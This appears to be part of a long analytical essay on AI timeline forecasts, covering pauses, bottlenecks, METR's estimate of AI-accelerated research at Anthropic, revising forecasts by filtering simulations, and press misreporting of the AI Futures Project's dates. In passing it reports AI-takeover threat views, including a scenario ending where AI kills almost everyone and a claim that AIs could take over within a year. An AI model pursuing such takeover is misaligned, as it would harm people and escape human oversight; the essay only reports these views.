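If there is a 30% chance of a three-year pause starting in January 2028, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44% by January 2029 and 51% a year later. The median moves from January to November 2029. This table gives the median for other probabilities and lengths of pause.

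| Chance of a pause | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | March 2029 | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| 30% | June 2029 | November 2029 | November 2029 |
| 40% | July 2029 | November 2030 | November 2030 |
| 50% | September 2029 | April 2031 | July 2032 |

If a pause has a 30% chance, the median is the same whether the pause lasts three years or ten, because the cumulative probability passes 50% before either would have ended. The length matters for later dates. The chance of an AC by January 2035 is 76% with a three-year pause and 65% with a ten-year one. Raising the chance of a three-year pause from 30% to 40% moves the median a whole year later, because too little probability remains in 2030 for the cumulative probability to pass 50% sooner. A pause doesn't change the probability of arrival in the years before it, so if the most likely year was one of those,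 it stays the most likely unless arrivals are concentrated just after the pause.

The forecasting panel that Oscar used gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Adding a 19% chance of a long pause starting in January 2028 to Halstead's AC forecast delays its median by 5 or 6 months, slightly less than the 7 to 9 months Oscar found for TED-AI.

Both calculations treat the pause as equally likely whether the AC is close or far away. Suppose instead that alarming capabilities prompt the pause, so that it has a 50% chance in futures where the AC would have arrived in 2028 or 2029 and a 15% chance in futures where it would have arrived later. The overall chance is still 30%, but the median for a three-year pause moves from November 2029 to February 2031. If a pause needs years of negotiation, it is more likely in the later futures. With a 10% chance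 in the 2028–2029 futures and 45% in the later ones, the overall chance is again 30%, but the median is March 2029. So to convert a forecast, the reader has to decide what would cause the pause, as well as how likely it is and how long it would last.

A pause may also delay transformative AI by less than its full length. If companies keep building data centres or working on algorithms during the pause, progress will be faster than usual once it ends.

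A pause can also come after some milestones. According to a reader's comment on the August update by Lifland and colleagues, AI stays at the level of top human experts in the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario, and achievements such as curing diseases only begin in the late 2030s. Such a pause would delay the effects that define transformative AI, but not the AC or TED-AI.

### Halstead's limits on takeoff length

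Some influences are too poorly understood to include in the model, and not all of them cause delays. The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and production, which would speed up "takeoff" (here, the time from AC to TED-AI), and it may also leave out bottlenecks that would slow takeoff down. Halstead accounted for both by editing the simulations after they had run.

To model the speed-ups, Halstead gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, drawn at random from four equally likely options: no limit, ten years, five years or two years. A 12-year takeoff therefore has a one-in-four chance of staying at 12 years, and the same chance of falling to each of 10, 5 and 2 years. The random draw reflects uncertainty about how strong the effect is.

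To account for bottlenecks, Halstead set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations. Halstead reasoned that real AI research has many more interacting steps than the model, and that some of them have to happen one after another. The AI Futures Project's example is the time needed to retrain an AI system with new algorithms, which its own model left out until recently.

The limits cut the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years by three quarters and the chance of one longer than five years by half. The minimum cuts the chance of a takeoff under six months by a quarter. Halstead thought that including chip research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". Halving their probability seems too small a cut to match that view, since if the model put it at 40%, it would still be 20% afterwards.

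Neither change affects the median takeoff time if it was already between six months and two years, but a longer median can fall a lot. If takeoff time is log-normal with a median of 3 years and σ = 1, 66% of simulations take more than two years. The two-year limit caps a quarter of those, which leaves 49% of all simulations above two years, so the median drops to exactly two years.

### Current evidence on delays

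The best evidence on supply comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that publishes energy forecasts. In November 2026 it warned that data centres' energy use could double by 2030 and strain electricity grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the projected capacity of 93 large AI sites at around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. If companies built every planned data centre in some of the main growth markets, those centres would need more power than the markets' current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA forecast.

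IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* (2026) puts the projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide at more than 2,500 gigawatts, though that includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. *The IEA Weighs in* lists waits of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also names advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, as a bottleneck.

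These shortages have already held back expectations. In June the IEA's central forecast for 2030 was still close to the one it had made a year earlier, even though five technology companies were spending more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing them could push demand above the current forecast after 2030. In the formula above, r would be below 1 for a few years and above 1 later, which would delay milestones around 2030 more than distant ones.

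A gas turbine ordered today won't arrive until about 2031, so it can't affect an AC that arrives in 2028. The leading company will mostly use data centres that already exist or are under construction. Memory and packaging are more likely to delay the AC or the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), because those shortages affect the next two years. Grid limits matter more for TED-AI, if takeoff needs a lot of extra computing power, and most for transformative AI, because changing the whole economy means running AI on an enormous scale.

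Voters can also obstruct data centre construction. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten US states on 3 November 2026, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that the industry lost nearly all of them. A data centre rejected in one town usually goes to another, so these votes are unlikely to delay the AC. If they spread until acceptable sites ran out, they would delay the same late milestones as a grid shortage.

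A ban could delay any of the milestones. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the magazine Reason, describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would leave coding tools alone and mainly delay SAR and whatever follows it. A forecaster should treat either ban as a possible pause and give it a probability. Averaging it into a small, certain delay would give the forecast the wrong shape, because the bill adds no delay if it fails and possibly many years if it passes.

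Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that use at work is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Slow adoption by dentists and builders doesn't delay the AC, SAR or TED-AI directly, since AI companies already use their own tools heavily. It does delay transformative AI, for which adoption is an extra stage. It can also delay the earlier milestones, because customers who don't buy AI don't pay for the next data centre. Slow adoption then delays both the capability and its effects, as in the third row of the table above.

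### Forecasters who expect long bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, doubts that AIs could keep accelerating AI research on a fixed amount of computing power. If Erdil is right, the shortages in the previous section matter far more, because progress could not outpace the supply of chips and electricity for long.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to accelerate while computing power stays the same. Small differences in the loop's strength have large effects, so two forecasters who agree on everything up to the first doubling of AI's capability can still be more than a decade apart on the tenth. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 27 months when each takes 20% less time than the last, and 13 years when each takes 20% more.

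The main reply to Erdil is METR's November report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads it as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up also happened during the shortages of memory and packaging, so a forecaster who extrapolates from it and then subtracts the full effect of those shortages would count part of that effect twice.

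This is good evidence against a bottleneck in the next year or so. It also weakens an argument for later dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research judged that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably take a fairly large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. A doubling in the rate of progress is such a break, whatever caused it.

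The report is much weaker evidence about Erdil's main point. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the report doesn't show what happens when that growth stops. Davidson similarly treats the report as a strong reason to expect the automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Mowshowitz also accepts that progress could still hit a bottleneck. A better test would be a year in which a leading company's computing power barely grew. If its AI kept improving faster and faster anyway, Erdil's position would be very hard to defend.

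## November 2026: revising a forecast after the model was surprised

When Lifland and colleagues published their August 2026 forecasts, they wrote that better methods and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". On 5 November, METR published an estimate that was very unlikely under the forecasters' model. The forecasters published new dates five days later.

### METR's estimate

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

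The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR also guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues combined these two figures to estimate that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The calculation gives 2^0.8 = 1.74 if the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale, or 1.8 if it is a share of the added speed. Starting from 1.9 instead of 2 gives 1.67 or 1.72, so 1.7 is a fair summary either way.

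The inputs are much less certain than the rounding. This table uses the logarithmic version.

| Overall speed-up | AI's part, if it causes 50% | AI's part, if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

### Why 1.7x was a surprise

A 1.7x speed-up in overall progress needs a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, because progress comes from both better software and more computing power, and AI researchers only speed up the software (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). With Kwa's growth rates from earlier (5x a year for software and 2.6x for computing power), software has to improve 2.1 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and 2.6 times as fast to make it twice as fast.

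Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving software 2.1 times as fast then takes a labour uplift of about 4.5x, and 2.6 times as fast takes nearly 7x. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the pace takes a larger uplift every month. Cotra roughly estimates that a doubling takes 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

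By contrast, Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of only 2.5x by mid-November, and the uplift for research as a whole should be even lower. Either he greatly underestimated uplift or METR's estimate of its effect is too high.

The August model gave a similar result. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

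The scenario *AI 2027* doesn't reach that level of AI-driven acceleration until about five months later. This is odd, because the same group had found that the world was running behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions at 65% of the predicted pace in February and 75% by July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Both comparisons can be right, since AI can be ahead of schedule in speeding up research while benchmarks and revenue lag. But they give very different dates, and in November the group relied mainly on the comparison of research acceleration.

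### The dates each method gave

Lifland and colleagues used six approaches to date the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Method | What it does | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace in a straight line | July 2027, or September with uncertain inputs |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff's reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
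| Uplift per capability point | Extends the growing effect of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes AI can make progress run away through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for uplift per capability point depend on when uplift began to grow. If the staff's reports are accurate, it was already growing a year ago, and the date is December. If AI did no meaningful automation until then, all the growth has happened in the past twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date is July.

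Most of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so the authors have a reason to expect SAR earlier than those methods suggest. The labour method could also give a date that is too early, because it relies on self-reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was weak evidence, citing its sample size, wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

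Like Kokotajlo's three anchors in August, these methods share much of their evidence, and the research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The methods that depend least on that model, labour uplift and automation levels, give some of the latest dates. Davidson's toy model also assumes that progress can keep accelerating without more computing power, which Erdil doubts.

### How filtering works

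The February 2027 date comes from the August model, with the same inputs.

1. Run the August simulations again.
2. In each simulation, look up how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026.
3. Discard every simulation in which that figure is far from 1.7x.
4. Use the SAR dates in the remaining simulations as the new forecast.

In an invented set of 1,000 simulations, the result might look like this.

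| SAR arrives | Simulations | Remaining after filtering | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 20 | 10% | 53% |
| 2028 | 200 | 10 | 20% | 26% |
| 2029–2031 | 300 | 6 | 30% | 16% |
| After 2031 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 5% |

The median has moved from 2029–2031 to 2027, although nobody has changed an input or moved a date by hand. The tail has shrunk most, because simulations with a late SAR rarely have AI speeding up research this much so early.

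The filtered date is earlier than the date from the straight-line extrapolation of research taste for two reasons. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026, which is a higher starting point than the extrapolation uses. The full model also includes the speedup from further automation.

Filtering the simulations on a second figure, a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, then moved SAR later. Most simulations that reached 1.7x in November had been below 1.2x in May, so they were growing faster than the ones this filter kept.

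Suppose the excess over 1x grows exponentially and SAR arrives when AI speeds up progress by 6x. If the May figure was 1.1x, the excess grew sevenfold in six months, doubling every 2.1 months. At that rate, it takes another six months to grow from 0.7 to 5, so SAR arrives in May 2027. If the May figure was 1.2x, the excess doubled every 3.3 months, and SAR arrives in late August 2027. Changing the May estimate by 0.1 therefore moves the date by more than three months, and nobody measured the May figure precisely.

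### The median moves to the mode

The authors' own medians for SAR ended up between May and November 2027, later than the filtered model's February and earlier than the labour method's mid-2028. The authors gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

In August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish author and gave TED-AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November, even the most cautious author gave it a much higher chance. Lifland's forecast changed even more. Interpolating linearly between his August percentiles gives the Automated Coder (AC) only about a 16% chance of arriving by November 2027. In November 2026, he thought SAR, a harder milestone, was more likely than not to arrive by that date.

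His most likely year probably moved much less. A log-normal distribution fitted to the 10th percentile and median of his August AC forecast peaks around August 2027, more than two years before its January 2030 median. So an early date was already the most likely, and the new evidence mostly removed probability from the 2030s and later. For SAR, the median and the modal year are now both 2027. Another year could be more likely only if an author put nearly all the remaining probability on it.

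For TED-AI the gap hasn't closed for everyone. Suppose one author gives it a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives 35%, and both give it a 20% chance (an invented figure) of arriving in each later year if it hasn't already.

| Chance by end of 2027 | Modal year | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2027 | 2027 | 2033 |
| 35% | 2027 | 2029 | 2036 |

Even the more bullish forecast has a 90th percentile six years after its median. The cautious author would have to give 2028 more than 35%, over half of the remaining probability, for it to be their modal year.

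### Filtering a model that has just failed

Filtering assumes that some of the model's simulations contain the right explanation, and uses the evidence to choose which to keep. When a model gave the evidence less than a 4% chance, the simulations that match it are those that happened to draw extreme inputs. They may have reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons, which would make their later dates unreliable.

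The forecaster should also trust the model less. Suppose they were 80% confident in the August model and 20% confident that it left out something important, and that a 1.7x speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance otherwise. After seeing the speed-up, they should be 56% confident that the model left something out. Filtering skips this step because it gives the model all the weight both before and after the speed-up is observed.

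The missing factor could make SAR either earlier or later. If AI that can do nearly all the coding speeds up research more than the model allows, progress from here could be faster than in the filtered simulations. If a one-off improvement in training caused the jump, progress could be slower. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but couldn't reach strong conclusions, which is a good reason for their personal forecasts to be wider than the filtered model's.

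Treating 1.7x as a known fact is a separate problem. A 4% chance is odds of 24 to 1 against, so to reach even odds, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the true figure is 1.7x or more than if it is lower. If it is only ten times as likely, the probability rises to 29%. Since METR says an overall speed-up of 1.3x wouldn't surprise it, someone who had believed the August model shouldn't have accepted 1.7x on this report alone.

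The better defence of the revision is that the August model never deserved that much trust. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's report, a system card for one of Anthropic's models had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the August forecast was already out of date when it was published.

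### Evidence that outsiders can't check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Cotra notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure.

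Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion is more credible because METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration and took no payment from Anthropic.

The cause of the acceleration matters because it affects how fast we should expect future progress to be. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which a new training method had made possible. A change like that can raise the rate of progress once without making it keep rising. METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 too.

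*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes another cause, faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, then changed position. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a big part of the explanation, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly got more productive would want to give them more experiments to run. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by 1.24x even if AI helps no more than before.

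Dividing 2x by 1.24x still leaves 1.6x, not far below the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Tadepalli's case therefore depends more on the size of the labour uplift than on this adjustment.

The 12x figure came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7x uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This fits the common assumption that a team must be 49 times as large to work 7 times as fast, since losing 98% leaves about one researcher in 49. Such a company would be close to passing the test that defines SAR, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree they were that dispensable.

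OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumption, that implies an uplift of only 1.3x, which speeds up overall progress by about 1.1x.

This is better evidence than an emoji poll, because people facing a trade-off have to think about what they would lose. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, so the 1.3x excludes any help that model already gave. OpenAI's researchers may also use AI differently from Anthropic's, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

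Together, Tadepalli's two causes give 1.24 × 1.1, or about 1.4x. That matches METR's estimate for all developers but is below the confidence interval for Anthropic. If Tadepalli's account is right, either the index exaggerates Anthropic's progress or something else, such as a better training method, also contributed.

Google DeepMind's recent models are some evidence for a smaller role for AI. Tadepalli argues that the company has caught up on public benchmarks even though its internal models seemed weaker, which is hard to explain if access to the best internal AI now decides who leads. Tadepalli admits that the company's internal models may still be behind.

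Lifland and colleagues can partly answer all this with the straight-line extrapolation. It assumes that the recent pace continues, with no further acceleration from AI, and still puts SAR in 2027. If the pace halved instead, the eight to ten months remaining in November would become 16 to 20, and SAR would arrive between March and July 2028. Even that is earlier than any of the group's August medians for AC except Kokotajlo's. So a lot of the revision comes from a higher estimate of how good AI's research taste already is. That estimate deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR's 2x, and research taste is much harder to measure than benchmark performance.

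### Too much revision, or too late?

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and writes that seeing nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028, with no slowdown, would be "surprising to me but not shocking". Mowshowitz also thinks many of the large revisions were late corrections, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

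The group's record gives that complaint some support. Kokotajlo revised his forecast to earlier dates in April, August and November. A forecaster who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests they are reacting too slowly. But three revisions is a short run, and he had moved his dates later throughout 2025.

Other forecasters reached similar or more alarming conclusions that month. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months. This agreement adds less support than independent forecasts would, because many of these people were responding to the same METR report.

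### From AI research to everything else

METR studied AI research at an AI company, so its report bears much more directly on SAR than on TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines dispute the link between the two. They expect progress beyond AI research to wait for things that faster AI research can't supply, such as data from other fields, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds about that.

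Davidson is less dismissive. Anthropic's researchers got about a 2x speed-up from extra AI labour without running out of experiments to test their ideas on. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists have made, but not a later bottleneck, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work, or be discoverable, only at larger scales, in which case AI researchers would still have to wait for bigger computers.

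The authors' TED-AI forecast is therefore more open to challenge than their SAR forecast. An author who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance is implying that, if SAR arrives before 2028, there is a 71% chance that TED-AI will follow before 2028 too. Someone who accepts all of METR's findings but thinks TED-AI is only half as likely to follow SAR that quickly would keep SAR at 70% and put TED-AI at 25%.

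## Reporting an uncertain arrival date: the press errors of January 2026

The AI Futures Project spent most of 2025 moving its forecasts later, then in 2026 moved them earlier. Several newspapers reported the 2025 delay in January 2026, after the group published the AI Futures Model, and made it look much longer than it was. They compared an old date with a new one that referred to something else and, in most cases, came from a different person.

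### What the newspapers compared

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly reported that the group had considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate coding. The article then gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. That date must have come from the model's website, which displayed a single run with every input set to its median. A note in the top left of the page explained that the medians were Lifland's. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented the displayed dates as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland told AXRP that the site used his numbers because he was the model's first author. The group has since switched the display to Kokotajlo's numbers because he is better known.

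The Washington Post also compared the 2027 modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians. Those medians were his own, but part of the gap still came from comparing a mode with a median.

The Independent explained the new model using a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He had written the post in November, before the model came out. Readers would have concluded that slow progress caused the whole delay, but in its announcement the group attributed most of it to better modelling.

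Inc magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

This table compares the press versions with the changes in individual statistics. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and a year given without a month means the middle of that year, following the group's convention.

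| Comparison | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | 2027, the modal year | 2034, superintelligence, one run with Lifland's median inputs | 7 years |
| Washington Post, using Kokotajlo's medians | 2027, the modal year | 2030, AGI median | 3 years |
| Superhuman coder, one run with Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 | 5 years |
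| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | about 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

The last four rows each compare like with like, and the differences still range from one year to five. A journalist who asked how far the group had postponed AGI could therefore have received several correct answers, but not seven years. About one of the seven years comes from replacing Kokotajlo's mode with his median, two and a half from his change of mind, and the other three and a half from switching to a harder milestone and to Lifland's inputs.

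The AI Futures Project calls the comparison of an old mode with a new median wrong "but tricky", and admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The announcement added to the confusion by stating near the top that the median forecast for full coding automation had moved by roughly three to five years, while using only Lifland's inputs for the detailed comparison further down. In April 2025, the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had been "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which was a fair summary of Kokotajlo's view but hard for a reporter to compare with other forecasts.

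Even after the clarification, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. Neither year was his median in January, and by October he had moved it to 2028.

After the November revision, press coverage was imprecise in the opposite direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That headline would have been accurate in January, when "next year" also meant 2027 and newspapers were reporting a delay. Even then, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for superintelligence was 2027, according to a reader of Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*. Readers can't tell what has changed from a headline that is true whether the probability is 10% or 60%.

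Specialists also oversimplify forecasts. Tadepalli correctly reports that Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but then summarises this as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. The author who gave 35% thought even TED-AI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

### Which question each statistic answers

The best single date to forecast depends on how errors are penalized. If the penalty is the number of years between the forecast and the actual date, the best forecast is the median, the date that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. Moving a forecast slightly later reduces the error if AI arrives after it and increases the error by the same amount if AI arrives before it, so the move lowers the expected error only when the later arrival is more likely.

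If the cost is the square of the error, the best guess is the mean, because

average squared error = variance + (guess − mean)².

The variance doesn't depend on the guess, so the total is smallest when the guess equals the mean. The mean is also useful for budgets. A foundation that plans to spend $10 million a year until AI arrives should expect to spend $10 million times the mean wait in years, however skewed the forecast is. If there is any chance that AI never arrives, the foundation also needs a cut-off date.

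The mode is the best guess if only an exact hit counts, as in a bet on the year. In the invented forecast from the first section, 2028 has a 15% chance of being exactly right and 2031 has a 9% chance. But if we leave out "never", a guess of 2028 is off by 3.7 years on average, and a guess of 2031 by 2.8.

Most people preparing for AI face a different problem, because being late usually costs more than being early. Suppose a government wants an emergency plan to be ready by date a, and F(a) is the chance that AI has arrived by then. Each year without a plan after AI arrives costs L, and each year of maintaining the plan before AI arrives costs E. Moving the date slightly later adds cost at a rate of L × F(a) and saves cost at a rate of E × (1 − F(a)). These balance when

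F(a) = E / (E + L).

If being late is as bad as being early, the government should aim for the median, which is July 2031 in the invented forecast. If being late is four times as bad, it should aim for the 20th percentile, October 2028. If being late is nine times as bad, it should aim for the 10th percentile, February 2028. So the percentile the government needs depends on how bad each error would be for it, and newspapers rarely print that percentile.

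The median alone also doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. Two of the log-normal forecasts described earlier have a median of 5 years, one with σ = 0.5 and the other with σ = 1. The chance of arrival within two years is 3% in the first and 18% in the second. Someone deciding whether to start an expensive two-year programme today would probably act differently in the two cases. The mode would mislead them too, because it moves earlier as a forecaster becomes less certain.

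### A standard form

The press errors in January suggest what a published forecast should include. The right-hand column gives these items for Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast of that month, using his own statements and Ord's reading of his published curve.

| Item | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Forecaster and date | Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2026 |
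| Conditions | Unclear whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown |
| Model output or final view | Final view, after adjusting the model |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 2027, December 2030, after 2050 |
| Modal year | 2028, counting in single years |
| Chance of arrival by fixed dates | 9% by the end of 2026, 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 |
| Chance of "never" | No separate figure, but part of the 6% he gave to no AGI by 2050 |
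| Change since April 2025 | Median from 2028 to December 2030, modal year from about 2027 to 2028 |

A reporter with this table would have found it hard to make most of the January errors. The forecaster's name would have distinguished Lifland's run from Kokotajlo's view, and the last row would have given the size of the change, so the reporter wouldn't have had to calculate it.

Filling in the form also reveals a contradiction. If the 90th percentile is after 2050, there is more than a 10% chance of no AGI by 2050, yet Kokotajlo had put that chance at 6%. He wrote that figure on 30 December and may have lengthened the tail before Ord saw the curve. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. That would leave only about 8% for 2028, too little for it to be the most likely year, so Lifland's figure is probably a few points too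 high. These discrepancies are small, but nobody would have noticed them in a forecast of a single year.

The conditions deserve their own row because they can be unclear even to the forecasters, as they were to Lifland and colleagues until August 2026. A reporter who leaves them out presents a forecast that assumes unhindered development as a forecast of what will actually happen.

The definition of the milestone should be precise enough that people can later agree on whether it has arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if it were more precise and came with predictions for the years before. The post had to supply its own definition of "powerful AI" before giving a probability of about 6% by early 2027. It would be useful to add predictions for earlier dates to the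 form, since readers could check them without waiting for AGI.

A forecaster who covers several milestones should also give the time between them separately. In the same interview, Lifland put his medians for the Automated Coder (AC) and TED-AI about three years apart, but his median for the time from one to the other was only about 1.25 years. A reporter who subtracted one median from the other would get a transition more than twice as long as Lifland's own estimate.

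Newspapers are unlikely to print a nine-row table for every forecast, but they can report most of its content in two sentences: In January 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all mental work by December 2030, compared with 2028 in his forecast the previous April. He gave it about a one-in-four chance of happening before 2029 and at least a one-in-twenty chance of not happening by 2050.

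The AI Futures Project's later updates already come close to this. In April 2026, for example, the group compared each new median with its older median for the same milestone, so a reader can safely repeat the change.

### Planning for a wide range

Even a better report leaves readers with decades of possible dates, and Ord thinks they should plan for all of them. He argues that the experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that many of them have wide ranges themselves. He compares choosing the most convenient date in the range to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only crude responses will be left.

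Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are neglecting late arrival. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different politicians will be in power, and different companies may be leading. China may have a much stronger chip industry, and public opinion may have changed after years of job losses. Plans that depend on today's officials will be less useful, and some proposals that are politically impossible today may be feasible.

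Late arrival also leaves time for slow projects, such as starting a research field or training students. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. In spring 2026 he gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value even if it were worthless once AI arrived. To match a project with immediate results, the book would only need to be 1.25 times as valuable before that 20% loss.

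The same calculation gives very different answers for people with shorter timelines.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | How many times as valuable the slow project must be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 73% | 3.8 |
| 86% | 7 |

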